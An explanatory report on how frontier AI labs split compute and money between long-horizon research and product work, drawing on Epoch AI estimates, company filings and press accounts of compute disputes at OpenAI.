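# Long-horizon research and near-term product development at AI labs

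## What counts as long-horizon research at an AI lab?

An AI lab is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence models. Frontier labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train models at or near the highest level of capability. They sell access to their models and also do long-horizon research, which has an uncertain payoff and isn't expected to produce results in time for the next product release. Both activities use the same chips and money, and many of the same people. How a lab divides these resources, and whether the research makes later systems more capable or safer, depends partly on what one counts as research. Research is harder to distinguish from product development at an AI lab than at most companies, because building the product consists largely of running experiments.

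### How a model reaches customers

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, the model processes vast amounts of text, split into fragments called tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. Training a full-size model takes so much computing capacity ("compute") that no lab can train many and keep the best, so engineers learn most of what they need from small models.

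*The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide from Hugging Face, which trains and hosts open models, describes how engineers test changes to a model's design. They start from a design that already works, change one thing, train a small model with the change and compare the two. They call this test an ablation. Under a rule they call "derisking", nothing enters the design until a test has shown that it helps. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the team ran more than 100 ablations, usually on a model a third that size that took about a day and a half to train on eight chips. In the team's experience, a change that hurts a small model is safe to discard, but one that helps may not help a large model, so promising changes need longer tests.

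Scaling tests deal with that second problem. A lab trains a series of models of increasing size, plots their performance and extends the curve to the size it wants to build. The method goes back to 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues fitted the relation between performance and model size, data and compute to many training runs, according to *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues asked how to split a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data. The curve can be hard to see. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its whole development process, small models do no better than chance on many mathematics and coding tests, so the team could not use the scores to tell a good recipe from a bad one. The team instead measured how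 much probability a model gave to the correct answer, which can improve well before the model starts getting answers right. It worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to one of 32 billion.

The final training run comes next and produces the model that the lab will release. Its main part, pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge. For frontier models, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, it took about 47 days on 1,024 chips. Pre-training is a very large single job, but most research compute goes to other work.

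Post-training turns the resulting model, which can only continue a text, into one that answers questions and follows instructions. The lab trains the model further on example answers, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. For Olmo 3, this took about nine more days. Ettinger and colleagues ran each step several times with different settings, because theory gives little guidance on which will work.

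Safety testing overlaps with post-training and continues after it. Testers check whether the model will help with dangerous tasks or behave in ways its makers did not intend, and the lab may add safeguards in response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop weapons. For release, engineers combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters for harmful content. The lab then serves the model, which means running it each time a customer sends a request. It uses what it learns from customers to make corrections.

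Compute, skilled staff and calendar time are all scarce along this path. The final training run uses a great deal of compute and takes weeks. Small experiments each use little compute, but hundreds of them use a lot, and they depend on researchers who can guess which changes are worth testing. Post-training needs less compute than pre-training but much more labour. Safety testing needs specialists and time, and because it happens close to the release date, an extra week of testing can delay the release by a week. Serving the model uses compute for as long as it has customers.

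Published schedules understate the time that research takes. Olmo 3 took 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, but its recipe already existed. Ettinger and colleagues warn that new research ideas could have lengthened the timeline substantially. Frontier labs work at a far larger scale and publish much less about how they develop their models, so the order of the stages is better known than the share of time each one takes.

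### Three ways to classify research

Governments have long needed to decide what counts as research, for statistics and for tax. The standard definitions come from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015); the OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Work counts as research and development (R&D) only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and recorded so that others could reproduce or use the result. Within R&D the OECD distinguishes three types:

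- **Basic research** is experimental or theoretical work whose main purpose is new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view".
- **Applied research** is original investigation that also seeks new knowledge, but "directed primarily towards a specific, practical aim or objective".
- **Experimental development** is systematic work that draws on existing knowledge, and produces more of it, in order to make new products or processes or improve existing ones.

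Experimental development is narrower than product development, which runs from the first idea to the market and may involve no R&D at all. The OECD suggests telling the three types apart by asking how far off the first application is and how wide a range of uses the results could have. It also recognises "oriented" basic research, which has no specific use in view but which its funders expect to help with a broad class of problems. Most basic research funded by companies is presumably of this sort.

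The organisation theorist James March studied how organisations choose between such projects. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) uses "exploration" for search, experimentation and risk-taking, and "exploitation" for refining and efficiently using what an organisation already knows. An organisation needs both, but they compete for the same resources. Exploitation has an advantage because it produces results sooner and more reliably, and those results are easier to trace to the people who produced them. Success at a familiar activity also brings rewards for doing more of it, which builds skill and leads to further rewards. An organisation can become so good at an inferior method that a better one, which it has hardly practised, looks worse.

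March illustrated the danger with a simulation in which an organisation of 50 people tries to learn 30 facts, each with two possible values. Nobody observes the facts directly. Members adopt beliefs from the organisation's official code, and the code is revised to match the beliefs of members who have more of the facts right than it does. When members adopt the code quickly, they soon all agree, even on some beliefs that are wrong, and no differing beliefs remain from which to correct the code. The organisation ends up with the most accurate beliefs when the code is revised quickly but members are slow to adopt it. The model is very abstract, but applied to a lab, it implies that if every team quickly adopts the standard recipe, the lab gains speed now and loses the variation that could produce a better recipe.

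Exploratory research can also be aimed at a practical use. In *Pasteur's Quadrant*, the political scientist Donald Stokes (1997) replaced the single line from basic to applied research with two separate questions: whether the work seeks fundamental understanding, and whether it is aimed at a practical use. Niels Bohr's work on the model of the atom fits only the first description, and Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting fits only the second. Louis Pasteur's work fits both, because he founded microbiology while trying to deal with spoiled wine and diseased livestock. Stokes called work like this use-inspired basic research.

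Stokes's company example is close to the situation of an AI lab. In *Completing the Bush Model*, he describes how Irving Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric manufactured, which scientists had never seen before the technology existed. Working out their physics won Langmuir a Nobel Prize and gave the company patents that protected its market position for years. Stokes ranked no corner of the table above another, as Klahr (2019) points out in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, though later writers often treat Pasteur's corner as the one all research should aim for.

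March's scheme is the closest of the three to the idea of long-horizon research, since both depend on how distant and uncertain the payoff is. The motive for a project is a poor guide to its horizon, because a project with an obvious use can be ten years from working, and a study begun out of curiosity can end up in a product within months.

### Four projects

The table applies the three schemes to work that a frontier lab might have under way at the same time.

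| Project | OECD type | March | Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new learning method | Basic research, then applied | Exploration | Understanding and use |
| A scaling experiment for the next model | Applied research and experimental development | Mostly exploitation | Use, often understanding too |
| An interpretability study | Basic or applied research | Mostly exploration | Understanding, usually with a use in mind |
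| A chatbot feature | Usually not R&D | Exploitation | Not research |

Suppose a new learning method would let a model keep learning from its own work after training ends. Research on it is oriented basic research because nobody knows in advance whether a given approach will succeed, the payoff is distant, and a success would matter for almost any model. If an early result looks good and the lab sets up a new project to build the method into a particular system, the work becomes applied research. The OECD observes that in companies, the creation of such a project often marks the boundary between basic and applied research.

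The scaling experiment is harder to classify. Its purpose is to choose the size, data and settings of a model that the lab will sell within months, so it is experimental development. It resembles one of the OECD's examples from chemistry, in which optimising a reaction in the laboratory is applied research and scaling up the optimised process is experimental development. But the same training runs also measure how performance depends on compute and data, which can guide the design of models the lab has not yet planned. This is new knowledge with a practical aim, so the experiment is also applied research. The two test questions lead to different classifications, because the first application is near but the range of uses is broad.

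*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a successor to *Olmo 3*, is an example of the overlap. It tested a new architecture at 7 billion parameters and kept nearly all other settings the same to make the comparison fair. The new model reached the same prediction error on web text with 35% fewer tokens. The project produced both a usable model and a finding about architectures that any other lab could use.

The final training run raises a similar difficulty with far more compute at stake. The OECD counts a pilot plant as R&D while its main purpose is to gather data and experience, even if the operator sells some of the output, but stops counting it once it runs as an ordinary production unit. For the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, which both tests a design and supplies electricity, only the extra cost of the experimental part counts. A final training run also tests a recipe, at a scale the lab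 may never have tried, while producing the model that customers will pay for. An accountant would probably struggle to separate the two costs. The term "research compute" avoids the problem because it covers all the compute a lab uses for research and development, including final training runs, and excludes only the compute used to serve customers.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and projects in this field fall into different categories. An October 2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* is about the geometric structures inside a model that performs a counting task. It is close to basic research, although the team says it wants to understand models in order to plan for safe AI. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text, which is nearer to applied research because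 it yields a tool. A whole team can also move towards applied research. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why his group had turned towards tasks that stand in for safety problems and that it can test on today's models. Like Langmuir, these researchers study phenomena that exist only in the technology their employers build.

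The OECD excludes new user functions in existing software from R&D, along with anything else that engineers build by known methods, so adding folders for old conversations to a chatbot would not count. A feature that remembered a user's preferences would also be excluded if it only stored notes, but it would count as R&D if building it required solving a technical problem that nobody had solved.

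### Spillover, cumulative research and compounding returns

Three more terms describe what happens to a result once a lab has it. A **spillover** is a benefit of research that goes to someone who did not pay for it. Alibaba, a Chinese company, started from the architecture of Meta's Llama when it trained its first Qwen models, and the developers of Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3. Both inherited what Hugging Face describes as the accumulated knowledge of thousands of earlier experiments.

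Research is **cumulative** when later results depend on earlier ones. The Qwen case is also an example, since Llama's architecture combined choices that earlier papers had proposed, according to *The novelty exposed*. Research has **compounding returns**, a stronger condition, when its results make further research faster.

Research can be cumulative without compounding. A team might improve a training recipe four times, with each improvement depending on the ones before it. If every improvement takes four weeks, the work is cumulative but its pace doesn't change. If each improvement also halves the time an experiment takes, and the number of experiments per improvement stays the same, successive improvements take four weeks, two weeks, one week and half a week, and returns compound. But the team would probably find the easy improvements first. If each new improvement takes twice as many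 experiments as the last, the two effects cancel, and every improvement takes four weeks again.

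## How do labs divide compute and money between research and products?

Labs rarely publish what they spend on research. The best figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI companies, and from documents that some labs have filed before going public. At each of the few labs these figures cover, research takes about half of the compute or more, and final training runs take less than a quarter of that research compute. Outsiders know much less about how labs divide the rest between the next product and long-horizon research.

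### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI owned hardly any chips in 2024 and rented its compute, so its cloud bill covers nearly all the compute it used. The Information and The New York Times reported on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute (running models, mostly for customers) and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years in its accounts, so the $1 billion was only part of what it spent on research compute that year. Epoch assumed the period was two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates "training" from "research", so Epoch added the two together.

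The result is $5 billion of research compute and $1.8 billion of inference compute, or 74% and 26% of a total just under $7 billion. The guess about the accounting period makes little difference, since research's share would be 80% if OpenAI spread the cost over four years. The documents are a larger source of uncertainty because they relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch notes that OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion and was losing a lot of money, which fits a compute bill of this size.

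Epoch estimated the cost of the final training runs separately. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges gives about $390 million. For the other models released between spring 2024 and spring 2025, Epoch estimated the number of operations in each run and converted it to dollars. The final runs cost about $500 million in total, so GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that.

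Final training runs therefore accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute and 7% of its spending on all compute. The other $4.5 billion of research compute, about two-thirds of total compute spending, went to experiments, basic research, unreleased models, and synthetic data (training material that models generate).

OpenAI's compute spending shifted toward inference in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists a reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for that year, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the split between research and inference as roughly even, or about $8 billion each. Inference spending more than quadrupled in a year while research spending grew by about 60%, so research's share of the total fell substantially. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion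 on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI in 2024 could have been unusual. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated Epoch's analysis for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. They also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate what the final runs cost. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about three months later, because a lab pays for a model's development before releasing it.

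To turn the size of a training run into dollars, Denain and Wu used this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and a chip price of $1.50 to $3 per hour. On the type of chip they assumed, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.2 million at the highest utilisation and lowest price, and $5.6 million at the lowest utilisation and highest price. They ran 50,000 simulations with values drawn from the ranges. Each simulation applied one utilisation rate and one price to all the models, because both depend largely on market conditions. Errors in these numbers therefore do not average out across models.

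The central estimates are that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million of research compute (about $32 million) and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million (about $27 million), compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. The finding that final runs are a minority of research compute looks solid, because the estimates would have to be too low by a factor of two or more to overturn it. The differences between the companies are much less certain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models' final runs, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), which is a lower bound because total research spending still includes work on Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only compute bought from other companies, not the hardware it owns, so its true share may be below 12.3%.

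The spending periods are also a little uncertain. Denain and Wu give MiniMax's $141 million as the total for the year to September 2025, but a separate breakdown by Epoch AI gives $142 million for only the nine months to September 2025. One of the periods is probably wrong. If MiniMax spent the money in nine months, it spent more on research over the full year and the 22.6% is too high. For Z.ai, the same two analyses imply that spending rose from $33 million in the second half of 2024 to $183 million in the first half of 2025, which is possible but very steep.

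Denain and Wu also used the figures to test whether followers need fewer experiments. A lab behind the frontier can read papers, study the leader's models or train on their outputs, so it should be able to skip many of the failed experiments the leader had to run. If so, followers should use a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax's fit also mostly disappears when the Hailuo models are excluded. Z.ai's result may reflect that following a known recipe can still take many tests, as it did for Hugging Face with SmolLM3.

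Epoch's separate breakdown covers all costs at MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, with 45% going to research compute, 12% to inference compute and 15% to staff. Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of the year, with 59% going to research compute, 3% to inference compute and 23% to staff. Z.ai therefore spent about $20 on research compute for every dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. Its revenue in those six months was only $27 million. A lab with few customers needs little inference compute, so a high research share may reflect low sales more than a strong commitment to research.

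### Anthropic

For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch relied on The Information's reporting. Anthropic's optimistic projection in December 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies costs of $9.7 billion. Of that, $4.1 billion went to training, which Epoch treats as research compute. Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was 40%. Epoch therefore attributed the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, to inference compute. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else. On these figures, research compute was 42% of all costs and 60% of compute spending.

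The $9.7 billion probably understates total costs because it is based on EBITDA, a measure of loss that leaves out items such as the falling value of equipment. Anthropic later disclosed an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). With revenue of $4.5 billion, that loss implies costs above $12.5 billion, of which research compute would be at most about a third. The 60% share of compute does not depend on total costs.

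The gap between Anthropic's research share of 60% in 2025 and OpenAI's 74% in 2024 may come largely from accounting. When Amazon or Google sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the compute and counts it as its own. Before 2026, Microsoft ran OpenAI's models in its own products, and OpenAI did not pay for that compute. Epoch's high estimate is that Microsoft used about a quarter as much compute to run those models as OpenAI used in total. If that was true in 2024, counting Microsoft's use would lower OpenAI's research share to 59%.

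A more authoritative source became available on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a public sale of shares. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of this went to R&D, and probably less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If everything else was research, Anthropic spent about $6 billion or more on research compute in six months, compared with $4.1 billion in all of 2025. This figure is uncertain because the customer share is an estimate and some of the spending may belong to neither category.

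Anthropic's research share therefore seems to have held steady or risen while OpenAI's fell, even though Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year. One reason could be that Anthropic now needs much less compute for each dollar of sales. Inference cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 on Epoch's figures, and would be below 20 cents in the first half of 2026 on Downing's. The two figures come from different methods, so the real fall may be smaller. Growing sales need not crowd out research if serving customers gets cheaper quickly enough, though the revenue may or may not cover the cost of the research.

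Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to a brief item on a Chinese business news site, TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). That was 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, and more than the company spent in the entire first half. Together with the first-half total, these figures imply spending of about $3.4 billion in the first quarter and $5.5 billion in the second. Revenue also rose, to $17.0 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the amended, unaudited accounts. Anthropic blamed this mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges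 for matching donations.

Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's Epoch data note, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In 2023 Anthropic spent $433 million, less than it now spends in a week. The company has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. These agreements set how much Anthropic must pay over many years, but not how it will divide the capacity between research and customers.

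### Labs with less detailed figures

OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to sell shares in 2027. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of the costs went to Microsoft. That is about the size of the $16.3 billion compute bill that Epoch lists, although the payments to Microsoft may not all have been for compute.

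SpaceX, which owns the lab SpaceXAI, listed its shares in June 2026. Its spending on data centres is a poor measure of the lab's compute use because SpaceX rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. Compute use is also hard to measure at Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Their parent companies supply their compute but also run advertising and other services on AI chips, and Epoch could not clearly separate the labs' use from the parents'.

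For these labs, Epoch estimates total computing capacity rather than spending, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The estimates combine research and inference, so they don't show how each lab divides its compute between the two.

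The table brings together the figures that do separate research from inference.

| Lab and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Probably $6 billion or more | Probably under $3 billion | Probably over 67% |
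| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

### Dollars and operations

These shares measure spending, and a dollar does not always buy the same amount of computation. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025 but had about 68% as much capacity at the end of the year. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them because many are Amazon's and Google's own designs. Epoch also says the capacity estimate could be wrong, because it relies on a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI wrote for its investors.

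Prices also distort comparisons of spending over time. Half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 went to short-term capacity at high prices, so its computing power grew less than its spending.

Experiments probably take a smaller share of a lab's computation than of its research budget, because final runs use chips more efficiently. Engineers plan a final run carefully to keep the chips busy, while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs took 10% of the research money and achieved 35% utilisation, and everything else achieved 20%, final runs would account for about 16% of the operations. Denain and Wu make the same point without giving a number.

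### How much of the research is long-horizon?

None of these figures measures long-horizon research, and no lab publishes the share of its compute or money that goes to it. Company accounts put the cost of training small models to choose next month's training recipe under the same heading as the cost of a ten-year project on a new learning method.

The published figures do set limits. Let *f* be the share of research compute that goes to final runs, and let *k* be the amount a lab spends on other work for its coming releases for each dollar it spends on final runs. Whatever is left is the most that could be long-horizon research:

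long-horizon share = 1 − *f* × (1 + *k*)

Epoch has estimated *f* for three companies, but nobody outside the labs knows *k*. The table shows the result for a few possible values.

| Company | *f* | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 90% | 81% | 62% | 33% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 88% | 75% | 51% | 14% |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 77% | 55% | 10% | 0% |

The column for *k* = 0 gives an upper limit that no real lab reaches, because it assumes that a lab runs no experiments to prepare for a final run. The long-horizon share falls to zero if preparing a release costs a little over nine times as much as the final run at OpenAI, or about three and a half times as much at MiniMax. Neither ratio is unreasonable for a company that tests hundreds of changes, trains models it never releases and generates much of its own training data. OpenAI's long-horizon research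 could therefore have used between zero and about $4.5 billion of compute in 2024.

In its accounts, OpenAI labelled $2 billion of compute spending "research" and $3 billion "training". If all the "research" was long-horizon and all the "training" was for coming releases, the long-horizon share was 40% of research and training compute combined and 29% of all compute, which would correspond to a *k* of about 5. But some of the "research" may have been experiments for GPT-4.5, and some of the "training" may have been exploratory.

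The range for Anthropic's long-horizon research is just as wide, from nothing to $3.7 billion of compute in 2025, if its final runs took about the same share of research compute that year as OpenAI's did in 2024. The lower end would again mean that every experiment was for a coming release.

A small share can still be a lot of money at a lab growing this fast. Research probably made up two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If that share held in the third quarter, and only 5% of the research spending was for long-horizon work, Anthropic was spending about $1.3 billion a year on long-horizon research compute. That is more than three times the entire research compute spending of MiniMax and Z.ai in the periods that Denain and Wu studied. A lab growing at this rate could halve the long-horizon share of its research and still do more long-horizon research than the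 year before.

Some long-horizon work, such as the theory behind a new learning method, needs skilled people more than chips, so its share of researchers' time could be well above its share of compute. MiniMax and Z.ai disclose what they spend on staff, but those totals do not show what the staff were working on.

Better disclosure would narrow the range. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that the public should be able to track how labs allocate their compute. It includes a first snapshot from inside Anthropic, where safety work took about 6% of research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Reporting by horizon would be harder, because some experiments serve both the next model and later ones. A lab could avoid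 most of that difficulty by reporting what share of its research compute went to projects tied to a planned release.

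## What happens inside a lab when research and products compete?

A lab's annual research spending is the sum of many smaller decisions about which teams get chips each month. At OpenAI, researchers apply to senior executives for computing "credits", according to a February 2026 Financial Times report that also ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Staff told the Financial Times that people working on anything other than language models often got no credits, or too few to show whether an idea worked. OpenAI's leaders deny that the company has put its chatbot ahead of research.

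### Who gets the chips

OpenAI has changed how it allocates compute several times. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that in 2023 and 2024 the company reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and a team that needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute. OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. Half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told Kahn that senior managers routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team of about 25 still published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said it had to give up more ambitious ideas.

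By late 2025, OpenAI was reviewing its research projects more often. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), chief research officer Mark Chen said that he and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki went through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months and ranked them. He said that allocating compute was one way to tell the research organisation's roughly 500 people what mattered most. Some researchers tried to get chips through side deals. Chen found it hardest to tell a team that OpenAI could not fund its project for now.

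In June 2026 Chen said that OpenAI was becoming a little more directive. In Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), he explained that leaders give large blocks of compute to three to five bets from each part of the research organisation. They also give managers flexible pools of compute. Managers can spend these on ideas that leaders have not chosen or on existing projects, so the pools are not reserved for exploration.

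In May 2026, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, described how the company divides its compute. The episode notes to Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026) mention daily meetings to allocate it among model development, employees' own use of models, and customers. In the interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, Rao said that each team explains what it would do with the compute and the group then discusses the likely return. Anthropic can change the allocation quickly because it can run any of these workloads on chips from Amazon, Google or Nvidia.

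Rao also said Anthropic will not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if that makes customers harder to serve. Its employees' use of models also takes compute that could bring in billions of dollars of revenue. Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes how the shortage has affected customers through outages and usage limits, including caps at peak hours. A source also told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money, so the minimum probably applies over weeks or months and not at every moment. The minimum doesn't necessarily protect long-horizon research, because preparing the next release is also model development.

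Giving a project only part of the compute it needs can do as much damage as refusing it. A promising result in a small model needs a series of larger tests before anyone should believe it. In an interview that appears in Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, Pachocki said that he ranks methods partly by whether he expects them to scale. A team with too little compute can't produce the evidence it needs to get more. The lab also never finds out whether it was wrong to refuse, since nobody runs the experiment. March described a similar trap.

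### The dispute at OpenAI

Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, which then had 800 million users. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One person said that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year. A former senior employee said that anyone outside the main projects "always felt like a second-class citizen".

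Competition increased in the last weeks of 2025, as Google's Gemini 3 outperformed OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks and Anthropic's models got better at writing code. In December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". In his memo, he called for a faster, more personal and more reliable ChatGPT, and shelved work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to The American Bazaar. Because all three were products, the memo shows OpenAI choosing one product over others, and is weak evidence that it took compute from research. The staff complaints are better evidence, but they concern a change that had begun months earlier.

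Three people named in the report left over the shift, for different reasons. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that his team was moving from impartial research to work that promoted the company. Two people said Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, had the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Only Jerry Tworek is known to have left after a dispute over compute.

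Tworek was a vice-president of research and had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which think through a problem at length before they answer. He announced his departure on 5 January 2026, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). He wanted to work on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for compute and staff, which led to a stand-off with Pachocki. According to people familiar with the dispute, Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising.

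Chen rejected the staff's account. He told the Financial Times that "long-term, foundational research" was still central to OpenAI and took most of its compute and investment. He also said that researchers were pursuing hundreds of projects they had started themselves, on questions beyond any single product.

### Can both accounts be true?

Chen and the staff could both be right, because Chen was describing the total and the staff were describing its distribution. Suppose OpenAI's three main research groups each have five big bets, and these 15 projects use 80% of research compute. At the 2025 figure of about $8 billion, each would get an average of $427 million. The other 285 projects on Chen's list would share $1.6 billion, or about $5.6 million each. At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for about 320 chips running all year, enough for many small experiments but not for a test near the scale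 of GPT-4.5. OpenAI would have hundreds of exploratory projects, and many of the people running them would say they could not validate their ideas.

If "foundational" research includes new ways of training language models, a lab could spend most of its compute on it and almost nothing on alternatives to language models. Chen's figure is also compatible with the change the staff described, since foundational research would still have a majority after a fall from 80% to 60%.

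Chen's claim that foundational research gets most of "our compute" is harder to accept if that includes the compute that serves customers. Epoch estimates that research of every kind took only about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, so foundational research could hardly have taken most of the total. The claim is more plausible for research compute alone. If final training runs took 9.6% of research compute, as they did in 2024, other work for coming releases would have to take less than about 40% for the claim to be true. OpenAI might meet that condition, but the split between "research" and "training" in its 2024 accounts is slight evidence against it.

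In December 2025 Chen had made the weaker claim that exploration gets more compute than training "the actual artifact". This agrees with Epoch's estimates for final training runs but doesn't establish what share of compute goes to long-horizon research.

The Tworek dispute is weaker evidence of commercial pressure than it first appears, because Tworek and Pachocki shared a long-term goal and disagreed about the method. In the interview that Chiang transcribed, from about March 2026, Pachocki agreed that continual learning was essential and said that OpenAI was already working towards it. He preferred in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the instructions and examples in its input without changing its parameters. Tworek thinks that models will remain limited until they learn directly from data as they go, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says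 Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*.

However, Pachocki's method also improves the models OpenAI already sells. His scientific judgement and the company's commercial interest led to the same decision, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. People who lost an argument over resources may judge the whole company by that dispute, and Chen needs to recruit researchers who want freedom.

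OpenAI's own records could settle much of this. The most useful would show each project's monthly compute from early 2025 to mid-2026, whether the project was tied to a planned release, and whether it used a language model. Chen would be right about the total if the share for untied projects stayed above half, and staff would be right about the direction if that share fell sharply as Gemini and Claude improved. Data on how much compute each team requested and received would test the staff's other complaint by showing whether projects outside language models did worse than others with similar early results. Settling the Tworek dispute would require a trial of both methods with the same compute.

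### What OpenAI has done since

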